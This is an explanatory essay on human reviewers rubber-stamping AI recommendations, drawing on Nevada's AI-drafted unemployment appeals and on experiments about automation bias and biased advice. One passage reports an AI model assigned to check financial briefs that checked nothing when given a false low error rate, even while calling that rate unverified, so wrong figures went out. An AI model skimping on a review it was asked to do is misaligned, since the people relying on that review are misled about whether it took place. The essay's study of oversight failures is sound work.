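# Rubber-stamping of AI recommendations by human decision makers, and its effect on expertise and understanding

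## What is rubber-stamping?

Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without assessing the case in a way that could have led to a different result. Officials could do this with a colleague's memo or a clerk's draft long before computers. It matters more now because many organisations let software recommend a decision, require a person to approve it, and rely on that person to catch the software's mistakes. Spatola observed in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. He worries that policymakers will confuse the presence of a human with human judgment.

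### One appeal, from draft to signature

Nevada's employment agency, the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), is a good example. When the state refuses someone unemployment benefits, that person can appeal, and an official called an appeals referee holds a hearing. Until recently the referee heard both sides, studied the documents and wrote the decision. In 2026 the agency prepared to give much of this work to a tool run by Google, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes how the software receives the transcript of the Zoom hearing, compares it with similar cases and with state and federal law, and sends the referee a recommended decision to verify. The software can recommend approving, denying or modifying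 the claim, and the ruling takes effect only if the referee signs it.

An imaginary claimant, a warehouse worker, says that her supervisor told her not to come back. Her employer says that she quit, and people who quit without good cause generally get no unemployment benefits. The exhibits include a text message from the supervisor. The tool produces a draft that upholds the denial, with a summary of the facts, the relevant statute and a conclusion.

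A referee who decided this appeal alone would have to read the exhibits, notice the message, decide whom to believe, find the right provision, and ask whether the facts fit it. She would then have to write out her reasoning, which often exposes a weak argument. Once a finished draft is on the screen, she can skip all of these steps. She can read the draft, find it coherent and sign it, and the claimant will receive the same ruling, word for word, as if she had spent an hour with the file and reached the same conclusion.

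The agency found two faults when it tested the tool on old appeals: the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law, and it did not gather information from all the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, says that his staff have fixed both. They still show how unequal errors are from the reviewer's chair. A referee can look up a suspicious statute. A missing exhibit leaves no gap in the draft, so she will notice it only if she goes back to the record or remembers it from the hearing. (She did at least run the hearing. Many people who approve automated recommendations have never met anyone involved in the case.)

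How much of the old work the referee still does depends partly on how long the review takes. Officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, while an unaided decision takes from ten minutes to several hours, and that human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. Reviewing a simple appeal may therefore take as long as deciding it used to, but reviewing a hard one takes much less time. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the saving as time spent writing the determination. Little of the referee's thinking is lost if she spent that time mostly typing, but a good deal is lost if she also used it to work out what she thought.

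In its award entry *Transforming Public Service* (2025), Nevada DETR claimed that the tool lets referees concentrate on witness credibility and fine points of law, and cuts turnaround time by up to 75%. But the entry is promotional, and the newspaper later reported that the agency was still testing the tool and struggling with its accuracy. The entry's closing table lists four results, but not how many drafts referees changed. One of the results is greater consistency between cases, which would also increase if referees signed every draft unchanged.

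### The terms

Nevada's tool is a *decision support system*, software that gives a person a recommendation, score or draft for a decision that the person formally makes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, stressed in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that such software has already determined which data are relevant and what to infer from them by the time a recommendation appears.

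Some systems flag cases for review without recommending an outcome. Several American states are buying tools that scan food-stamp applications for possible errors, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects benefit claims for review and leaves the outcome to staff. An official who receives a selected claim has no recommendation to approve, but she could still assume that the claim is wrong. That would be a mistake, because the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of these reviews identify a payment error.

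A system has a *human in the loop* when a person must act before its output takes effect. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) uses the phrase more widely, for human oversight, intervention and collaboration at strategic points in an automated process, but the narrower sense fits approvals better. The *reviewer* is the person who approves, changes or rejects the recommendation. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation, and the *override rate* is the share of the reviewer's decisions that are overrides.

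*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Writers sometimes use the term more loosely. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) applies it to any tendency to believe computers or follow their advice, which would count following good advice for good reasons as a bias. *Overreliance* means following advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting advice when it is right. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) found evidence that some people accept a system's suggestions blindly and others reject them on principle.

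Automation bias is a disposition, overreliance is a kind of mistake, and rubber-stamping is a way of handling a case. If the referee studies the warehouse worker's file for an hour, weighs the text message and wrongly agrees with the draft, she has relied on bad advice but hasn't rubber-stamped it. If she signs without reading, she has rubber-stamped the draft even if it happens to be correct.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, coined the term *quasi-automation* for a whole process that works in this second way, with people included as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated decision system. One of his examples is the driver of a partly self-driving car, who needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, too long for an emergency that lasts three seconds. Another is the EU border guard, who has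 on average 12 seconds to judge a traveller. Wagner also thought it highly unlikely that police would ignore a lead from software that screens passenger records. Facebook's contract moderators had a few seconds for each post. In all these cases, a human can be blamed for decisions made mostly by software.

Wagner proposed seven signs of quasi-automation. Four are too little time, too little training, too little support for stressful work, and missing information. A fifth is that the operator has to adapt to the system, rather than the system serving the operator. The sixth is the operator's legal liability for a failure. The more liability the operator bears, Wagner argued, the more likely it is that the organisation keeps the operator there to absorb it. The seventh is a lack of agency. The operator should have the authority to change the decision and should use it regularly, and someone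 who only very rarely disagrees with the machine probably has too little agency.

The label matters legally because special rules for fully automated decisions may not apply once a person takes part. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) warns that such rules can therefore give organisations an incentive to add a person who reviews decisions only superficially.

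Nevada's referees seem fairly unlikely to rubber-stamp, judging by most of Wagner's criteria. They have minutes to decide rather than the border guard's seconds, deciding appeals is their profession, and they have heard the witnesses. The remaining criterion is how often they will disagree with the tool, which is harder to interpret than Wagner suggests.

### Two reviewers who each approve 97 cases out of 100

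Suppose an AI system gives wrong advice in 3 out of 100 cases. Each case has one right answer, either grant or refuse. Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, both review all 100 cases, and each approves 97 recommendations and overturns 3. Ana overturns the 3 wrong recommendations, while Ben overturns 3 that were right.

| | Override rate | Wrong advice approved | Right advice overturned | Wrong decisions sent out |
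| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 3% | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Someone who signs everything | 0% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Ana and Ben look the same to a manager who sees only the override rate, although Ana removed every error and Ben doubled the number of errors. Ben did worse than a colleague who approved every recommendation without opening a file.

Ana's 97 approvals look like *justified agreement*. Agreement is justified when the reviewer has examined the case in a way that would have led her to disagree if the recommendation had been wrong. Ana's three corrections are good evidence that she examines cases this way. Luck is a poor explanation for them, because someone who overturned three cases at random would pick exactly the three bad ones once in 161,700 attempts. That person would overturn three correct recommendations, as Ben did, about 91% of the time.

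This doesn't prove that Ben picked at random. He may have read all hundred files carefully and judged three of them badly, in which case he didn't rubber-stamp any. Or he may have signed 97 without reading them and changed three because his office expects some changes. His case is realistic. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, people are bad at judging the quality of algorithmic advice and typically override it for the worse, though the paper is from 2021 and can only draw on studies of older systems.

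So rare disagreement is weaker evidence than Wagner made it out to be. With advice this good, a perfect reviewer disagrees three times in a hundred. But if someone knows the error rate from another source, they can use the override rate to work out the minimum number of errors that reviewers missed. Nevada's contract with Google required the tool to be correct in nine cases out of ten. If it is correct exactly that often, and referees change only 2 drafts in every 100, then at least 8 wrong rulings have gone out. Wrong rulings might still go out if referees change 10 drafts, since those might not be the 10 with errors.

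The tool's accuracy is harder to establish. Under the contract, a ruling counts as correct when state workers deem it correct. They can compare it with an earlier human decision on old appeals, but not on new ones. If a referee who has just skimmed the draft of a new appeal also judges the tool's accuracy, the accuracy figure and the override rate both depend on the same quick reading. Distinguishing Ana from Ben requires an independent check of the cases, such as a second reading by someone who has not seen the recommendation.

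### What is different about public decisions

The example assumed that every case has a right answer, but much of public administration involves cases that don't. The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term *street-level bureaucrats* for the social workers, police officers and teachers who deal with citizens directly and decide how a general policy applies to each person. Their *discretion* is the room that law and practice leave them to judge individual cases. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) build on Lipsky's theory and break discretion down into professional expertise, value judgments and practical rules of thumb. They also note that the outcomes at stake, such as a family's need for welfare services, are poorly and inconsistently defined. Two careful referees could disagree about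 whether a supervisor's angry text message amounted to a dismissal. A referee who signs the draft without considering that question deprives the claimant of a judgment that the law assigned to a person, even if nobody could ever show that the draft was wrong.

A public authority also owes the claimant a *statement of reasons*, which justifies its decision. An *explanation* of why the software produced a given output does not by itself meet that duty. A tool that drafts whole rulings makes the two harder to tell apart, because the draft already contains paragraphs written as reasons. Those paragraphs become the authority's reasons when the referee signs, whether or not she has thought about them. On review, a Nevada district court "cannot substitute its own judgment for the judgment of the appeal referee," as quoted in Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024). The court may therefore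 be deferring to a judgment that nobody made if the referee signed without exercising any.

A customer who distrusts one bank's lending software can try another bank, and unhappy customers put some pressure on a bank to review its decisions properly. A benefits agency faces that pressure only through appeals, courts and politics. Nevada has one unemployment programme, and it does not need a claimant's consent to put her appeal through the tool. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, objected in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, that claimants cannot opt out and that the programme exists for people who have nowhere else to turn. His objection is hard to argue with.

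The obvious harm of rubber-stamping is wrong decisions. It could also do harm in an office where every draft is correct, because people and organisations learn by deciding cases. First, staff may lose skills or never develop them. Nevada DETR praises its tool as an aid for training new staff, but a newcomer who learns the job from finished drafts may never learn to produce one. Second, staff may not understand the particular case. The referee who signed the warehouse worker's ruling may be unable to tell her why the text message didn't count. Third, the organisation may know less about its own decisions. DETR expects its referees' decisions and feedback to improve the tool over time. If the referees mostly sign what they receive, the agency will be feeding the tool its own output, and fewer people will notice when a rule starts to produce strange results.

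## Why do reviewers stop reasoning about the cases they approve?

Reading a file takes effort, and if the system is usually right, reading it usually doesn't change the decision. A conscientious reviewer can notice this and start skipping files. Other features of the work also encourage this, and some would affect even a reviewer determined to check everything.

### The effort calculation

Suppose that a reviewer weighs the cost of inspecting a case against what she can expect the inspection to save. She inspects only if

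error rate × chance of detection × loss > cost of inspection

The average harm that an inspection prevents is the share of recommendations that are wrong, times the chance that the reviewer notices an error when she inspects, times the harm that an undetected error does. Suppose she notices 90% of errors when she inspects, an undetected error does 100 units of harm, and an inspection takes effort equivalent to 2 units. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, an inspection prevents 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5 units of harm on average, so she inspects. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong, and she catches 45 of them and misses 5. If her agency then buys a better system that is wrong in only 2% of cases, an inspection prevents 1.8 units of harm but still takes 2 units of effort, so she stops inspecting. All 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations then get through, four times as many as before.

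With these numbers, the reviewer stops inspecting once the system's error rate falls below about 2.2%. Without inspection, the error rate must fall to 0.5%, a tenth of its starting value, for the agency to return to 5 wrong decisions in 1,000. Between those two rates, the public gets more wrong decisions than it did with the original, less accurate system.

This reviewer can only inspect fully or not at all. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) lets her choose how long to look, with each extra minute less likely to reveal an error. If she knows the error rate, she spends less time on each draft as the system improves, and errors get through at a constant rate until the system is so good that she stops checking. For example, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to sort out if it escapes, she stops checking when the error rate falls to about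 0.85%. At higher error rates, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, whatever the system's error rate. In that range, better software saves her time but doesn't reduce the mistakes that get through, which is less alarming than quadrupling them.

Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs of nine figures each against company filings. The prompt set a price on each lookup and each missed error, so that a full check was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it nearly always checked everything or nothing. At 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of the reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked every line in all of them. He then told it that drafts were wrong 3% of the time when the real figure was 30%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong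 figure after review, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Whenever a lookup exposed an error, the model corrected it. Telling it to treat the claimed track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

The model was following costs that Lijo had written into its prompt, and he says the result is not direct evidence about people. There is some evidence that people make a similar trade-off. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on overreliance in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. According to the book, nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates AI agents that work on long tasks.

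An employer who expects reviewers to stop making an effort might deliberately choose a less reliable AI. In a 2020 model by the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, an employer decides whether a person or an AI has the final say. The employer also wants the person to put effort into learning about the options, and it can be worth investing less in the AI's reliability to keep that effort up. The reviewer in the effort calculation stops making an effort even though she always has the final say.

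### Rare errors and attention

So far the example has assumed a 90% chance of detection, but that chance probably falls as errors become rarer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Riley (1997) for the finding that people become less vigilant when they monitor an automated system. Spatola similarly reports from his own research that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors when the system later went wrong. In the example, inspection stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection drops below 40%, even with the old system, which was wrong in 5% of cases. Inattention can therefore give reviewers a reason to stop inspecting, because they gain little from inspecting badly.

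She may also see a problem and decide not to act on it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to separate these two failures. *Sensitivity* is how well a reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. *Response bias* is her tendency to report an error given the evidence that she perceives, and it depends on where she sets her threshold, or *criterion*. People can adjust this criterion to suit the payoffs for correct detections and false alarms, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains. The standard measure of sensitivity is

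d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and overturns only 4% of the 950 right ones. She corrects 30 errors but introduces 38, leaving 58 wrong decisions, eight more than if nobody had reviewed anything.

Her d′ is about 2, so she is fairly good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but she objects too readily given how rare errors are. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the evidence follows the usual bell curves, she would do best to demand much stronger evidence before overriding. She would then fix about 16 cases and spoil about 6, leaving about 40 wrong decisions, the fewest she can achieve without getting better at spotting errors. She would also approve about 978 of 1,000 recommendations,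 including 34 of the 50 wrong ones, so a manager might think she was rubber-stamping even though she examines every case.

One kind of mistake is often worse than the other. If refusing benefits to someone who needs them is worse than paying someone who doesn't qualify, a reviewer should overturn a refusal on weaker evidence than a grant. The design of the screen can unintentionally change how much evidence she requires. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations which measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI will miss this change, because two designs can perform equally well but produce different kinds of error.

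### Advice first, file second

A reviewer who reads the recommendation before the file may never form a view of her own to compare with it. The first answer people see pulls their own judgment towards it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, and attributes this to participants anchoring on the number. The Nevada referee could make the same mistake. If she has already read in the draft that the warehouse worker quit, she may take the supervisor's text message as an angry reply to a resignation. Had she read the message first, she would have taken it as a dismissal.

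*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, simulates this in a welfare office. It introduces the "optimisation trap", in which the timing of advice, condensed information and workload reduce real review while the official keeps her formal authority. Four open-source language models played the officials who review eligibility decisions, and equations tracked their attention and trust. Over 12 runs and 16,070 decisions, all four models corrected fewer errors in routine cases when they saw the recommendation before making a provisional assessment. Their correction rate fell by between 16.7 and 43.1 percentage points.

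The paper presents these results as directional evidence from a simulation, not as estimates of human behaviour. That caution is justified, because a language model may react to the order of text in its prompt for reasons unrelated to how a caseworker reads, and the researchers themselves chose the equations for attention and trust. The results therefore don't show that a real benefits office would miss 43 more errors in every hundred. The more interesting result is that when the system became more accurate on routine cases, the simulated officials depended on it more in unusual ones, but only if the advice came first. Researchers can test this prediction on people, and some have already varied the order of advice in human experiments.

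### Files reduced to a score or a summary

Even a reviewer who ignores the recommendation can judge a case only on the information she has. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev et al., 2024) uses the example of a public employment service. Software predicts a jobseeker's chance of finding work from features such as age, gender and care duties, and recommends whether to pay for a training course. An adviser makes the final decision, in large part because he may know things that the software doesn't.

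A score makes it hard for reviewers to use what they learn about a case. For example, a jobseeker might tell her adviser that her mother will look after the children from next month. The adviser sees that the system gives her a 40% chance of employment, but he doesn't know how much her care duties lowered that figure, so he can't tell how far to raise it. He can either reassess her case from the full record or leave the score unchanged.

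The problem with written summaries is omissions, as in Nevada's test drafts. A referee who reads only the summary has almost no chance of detecting one, and reopening the file takes more effort, so summaries weaken the incentive to check on both counts. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that dependence becomes rational and lasting when approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it. Niu compares this to Tang dynasty China, where palace eunuchs began as the emperor's messengers and gradually gained the power to put some reports first and delay others. The emperor kept the right to decide, but the eunuchs influenced what he decided about. The analogy is not evidence about software, but the referee's position is quite similar.

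### Queues and targets

Time spent reviewing one case also delays the cases behind it. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models an office where cases arrive at random and a single team handles them. The AI drafts quickly, a person reviews the draft, and errors the reviewer misses may come back later as extra work. In the model, each additional hour of review catches fewer errors than the last, and some errors escape no matter how long the review takes.

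Waiting time in this model depends on a congestion factor, ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. The factor is 4 when the team is 80% busy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. An extra ten minutes on a file can therefore add much more waiting when the team is busy than when it is quiet. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who responds rationally to congestion raises the level of risk at which she checks a draft, and spends less time on the drafts she still checks. Some of the errors she lets through return and lengthen the queue.

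"Rationally" has a narrow meaning here, because the model counts only the staff time needed to correct an error. If the warehouse worker is wrongly refused benefits, believes the decision and never complains, she creates no extra work. The office then looks efficient, because the benefits she lost aren't counted.

Managers can also put pressure on reviewers through targets, and the savings they expect from the software may depend on hurried review. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool pays for itself even with full review if checking an output takes much less work than producing it, as when software copies fields from a form. In work that calls for judgment, checking takes nearly as much work as deciding, and the tool does not pay for itself. An agency that buys software to save time on difficult judgments will therefore save it only if reviewers check less than fully. A target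 based on the promised saving will be enough to make them do so, even if nobody orders it.

### Blame for disagreeing

A reviewer who has read the file and concluded that the recommendation is probably wrong may still sign off on it. If she overrides the system and turns out to be wrong, the mistake is hers alone, whereas if she wrongly follows it, she has made the same mistake as an approved tool.

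McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turn this into a model. A judge decides whether to jail or release a defendant before trial. She knows things that the algorithm doesn't, such as how the defendant answered questions in court, and the algorithm has data that she lacks. Society suffers a loss *a* if she jails someone who would have caused no trouble, and a loss *b* if she releases someone who then offends or fails to appear. A judge who cares only about these losses releases a defendant if the risk of trouble is no higher than

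a / (a + b)

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal loss, Δ, which the judge suffers only if she releases someone against the algorithm's advice and it goes badly. When the algorithm recommends jail, her threshold falls to

a / (a + b + Δ)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, she should release anyone whose risk is 25% or less. But if Δ is 4 and the algorithm recommends jail, she releases only those whose risk is 12.5% or less. She then keeps a defendant in jail if she estimates his risk at 20%, although by her own estimate, and by society's measure of the losses, he should go free.

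She already took the recommendation into account when she arrived at 20%, so she hasn't overestimated the algorithm. Better training about its accuracy would not change her decision. In signal-detection terms, Δ raises the amount of evidence she needs to disagree but doesn't affect her ability to judge the case.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as Δ grows, the judge never follows recommendations less often and society's expected loss never falls. If Δ is very large, she departs from the advice only when she is certain. The effect is strongest in uncertain cases, where her knowledge of the defendant could have helped most. In some settings any recommendation is worse than none, because the judge disregards more information than the algorithm supplies. This can't happen when Δ is zero, provided that she interprets the recommendation correctly.

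The model doesn't measure how large Δ is in any real court or office. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that it comes from fear of audits and public backlash, and from the general tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. In their model, a judge is penalized only if her override turns out to be a mistake. But for many officials even a correct override has a downside, because disagreeing takes extra work or annoys colleagues. Officials using one British Home Office tool, for example, are asked for reasons only when they reject its recommendation. Niu also mentions the reputational damage of seeming obstructionist.

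### When deference is sensible

Reviewers may approve because the system is reliable, and in the first example they are right to. When the system is wrong in 2% of cases, approving 1,000 recommendations unread lets through 20 errors, which cost 2,000 units at 100 each. Inspecting them all costs 2,000 units in effort plus 200 for the two errors the reviewer still misses. The old arrangement cost 2,500, even though it produced only 5 wrong decisions. If 100 units covers everything an error costs anyone, the reviewer should sign and spend her time on something else, and the agency should stop describing her signature as a safeguard.

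Overriding recommendations can also do harm. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that an official who does so can work against the goals for which elected politicians chose the system, because he doesn't know those goals, doesn't share them, or acts on his own prejudices. Advisers in different regions may also each make reasonable exceptions that add up to a policy nobody wanted.

But the calculation has to include the claimant's losses as well as the agency's. Suppose an error costs the agency 100 units in corrections and complaints and costs the claimant another 100 in missed rent. Approving everything now costs 4,000 units, while inspecting everything costs 2,400. A reviewer who feels only the agency's half of the loss from errors will still stop inspecting, which is rational for her but bad for the public. Benefits offices seem especially prone to this problem because claimants bear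 so much of the harm.

A reviewer deciding whether to inspect a case also needs the error rate for that kind of case, rather than the average for all cases. A system that is wrong in 2% of all cases might be wrong in 1% of 900 ordinary ones and 11% of 100 unusual ones. Inspecting an unusual case then saves 9.9 units on average and uses 2. A reviewer who goes by the 2% average never inspects the unusual cases, so she lets through 11 errors in the group where inspection was worthwhile.

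Reliability is hard to define when people disagree about what a correct decision is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of software that selects candidates for job interviews and whose maker defines fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority groups. It is unclear whether the employer's reviewer has to accept that definition. Langer and colleagues note that researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can measure how well people detect unfairness. A reviewer who defers to the software adopts its maker's view of fairness, and the system's accuracy gives her no reason to do that.

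Finally, she has to know how reliable the system is, and first impressions are a poor guide. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* cites older experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, and others in which people preferred human forecasts even after seeing that the algorithm's were better. In Lijo's model, believing that a system is ten times better than it is can add 33.5 minutes per task, including the time spent dealing with the extra errors. Believing that it is ten times worse adds about 7. He calculates that a reviewer must check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error before she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below his threshold of 0.85%. For the 2.2% threshold in the first example, the same formula gives 134. A system that is wrong 2% of the time is good enough to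 leave unchecked under that threshold, but it would produce 134 clean drafts in a row only about 7% of the time. Few reviewers have done anything like this much checking before they start to trust a system, and once they stop checking they collect no further evidence. If the law changes, or a new kind of claimant appears, the error rate can rise for months while the reviewer goes on approving drafts because of what she saw in her first weeks.

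## How often do people follow wrong advice in experiments?

Experimenters can plant wrong recommendations and measure how often people follow them, whereas in a real office nobody may ever find out which recommendations were wrong. The rates range from about one in twenty to about nine in ten. Much of that variation comes from how the experimenters set up the task and what they counted as following advice.

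### A low score beside a good evaluation

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked Dutch participants to imagine sitting on the board of a secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate.

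One of the three teachers had the lowest score, a 4, but one of the other two always had the worst written evaluation. Anyone who dismissed the teacher with the 4 was therefore following the score against the written evidence.

| | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
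| Study 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens are reasonable to test because Dutch school boards include lay volunteers. In the first two studies, the difference between how often people followed the algorithm and how often they followed the consultants could easily be chance. In the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm. They answered a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among those who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was small enough to be chance (6.9% against 8.8%). The scandal therefore probably explains most of the extra caution.

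Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that they found no automation bias. They tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, which is narrower than the usual meaning of the term. The test would have shown no bias even if people had deferred blindly to both, but hardly anyone deferred to either. Even the 11% may be too high. In the two citizen studies combined, 9.0% of those who saw an algorithm's score dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Presumably some participants chose carelessly or for reasons of their own, and some of those who dismissed the lowest scorer must have done the same.

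These results are encouraging, but the task made it easy to disagree because the contrary evidence was in the same small table as the score. In the Nevada appeal, by contrast, the referee would have to open the exhibits to find the supervisor's text message. Participants also made only one decision, so they had no chance to get used to a system that was usually right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that deference could grow as officials gain experience with reliable systems.

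Following the score may not have been a mistake. If such predictions are right 95% of the time, a school board could reasonably trust one over a paragraph from human resources. The participants who overrode the score may have relied too little on good advice.

### Advice that fits a prejudice

The second and third studies also tested what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype. For half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent. In the second study, 12.3% of them dismissed the lowest scorer when she had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one.

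This finding is rather fragile. It is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which assumes in advance that any effect will go against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Nearly all of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. The figures were 12.9% and 6.2% in that group, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% in the algorithm group. The contrast between the two groups could be due to chance, but the study gives little reason to think that people use algorithms in particular to act on their prejudices.

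The civil servants in the third study did the opposite and dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often (5.0% against 8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that people answering a survey through a government-linked panel may want to look unprejudiced. They point to older American experiments by Green and Chen (2019) that did find the pattern, with lay people relying more on a risk score when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one.

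In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination with people who hire and lend for a living. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how 528 members of the public first played the part of applicants, adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train simple machine-learning models that predicted how well each applicant would work or repay. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, somewhat less strongly, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

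The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third saw grades from the fair model, and a third saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told those with AI which model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had really done.

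The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Those without AI favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women, despite the warning. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians.

The professionals in this experiment mostly ignored the AI's advice, whether or not its makers had designed it to be fair. The Commission's own articles each report part of this result, so they seem to contradict each other. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow either kind of AI. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues put the share of cases in which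 professionals followed the advice at 55%. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between two applicants would agree with the AI 50% of the time. The share would be 55% if one professional in ten always obeyed the AI and the other nine tossed coins.

AI advice that only slightly influences each decision can do a lot of harm across many decisions. Suppose a company fills 1,000 posts, each time choosing between a man and a woman who are equally good. Without advice, it hires 500 women. If the AI always prefers the man and reviewers side with it 55% of the time, the company hires 450 women and 550 men, so women get 18% fewer posts than men. A manager would probably not see this as rubber-stamping, because the reviewers overrode the AI in 45% of cases.

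Participants also relied on the AI too little if the aim was to pick good workers and borrowers. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time, and having an AI didn't raise their earnings. The same choices count as overreliance if the standard is equal treatment.

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. This isn't good evidence of selective adherence, because a recruiter who prefers German applicants will agree with a pro-German AI more often than with a neutral one even if she never looks at the advice. If she used the advice selectively, her preferences would affect her choices more when she has the AI than when she works alone. The researchers checked this and found that preferences affected choices about as much with either AI as with none.

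People followed biased advice much more closely in a University of Washington experiment, described in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). In it, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with a simulated AI that had racial preferences. Names and affinity groups on the résumés signalled whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased in either direction, they followed its preferences. When it was severely biased, they chose the candidates it preferred roughly 90% of the time.

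Participants followed the AI's bias in either direction, which counts against the idea that people mainly accept advice that suits their prejudices. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people cannot adequately identify and correct an AI's biases. That seems right, but the participants had very little evidence from which to detect the bias. Wilson and colleagues controlled the quality of the résumés, and choosing either of two equally good candidates is defensible. The bias is visible only as a pattern across many choices, and the experiment's 1,526 scenarios come to about three per person.

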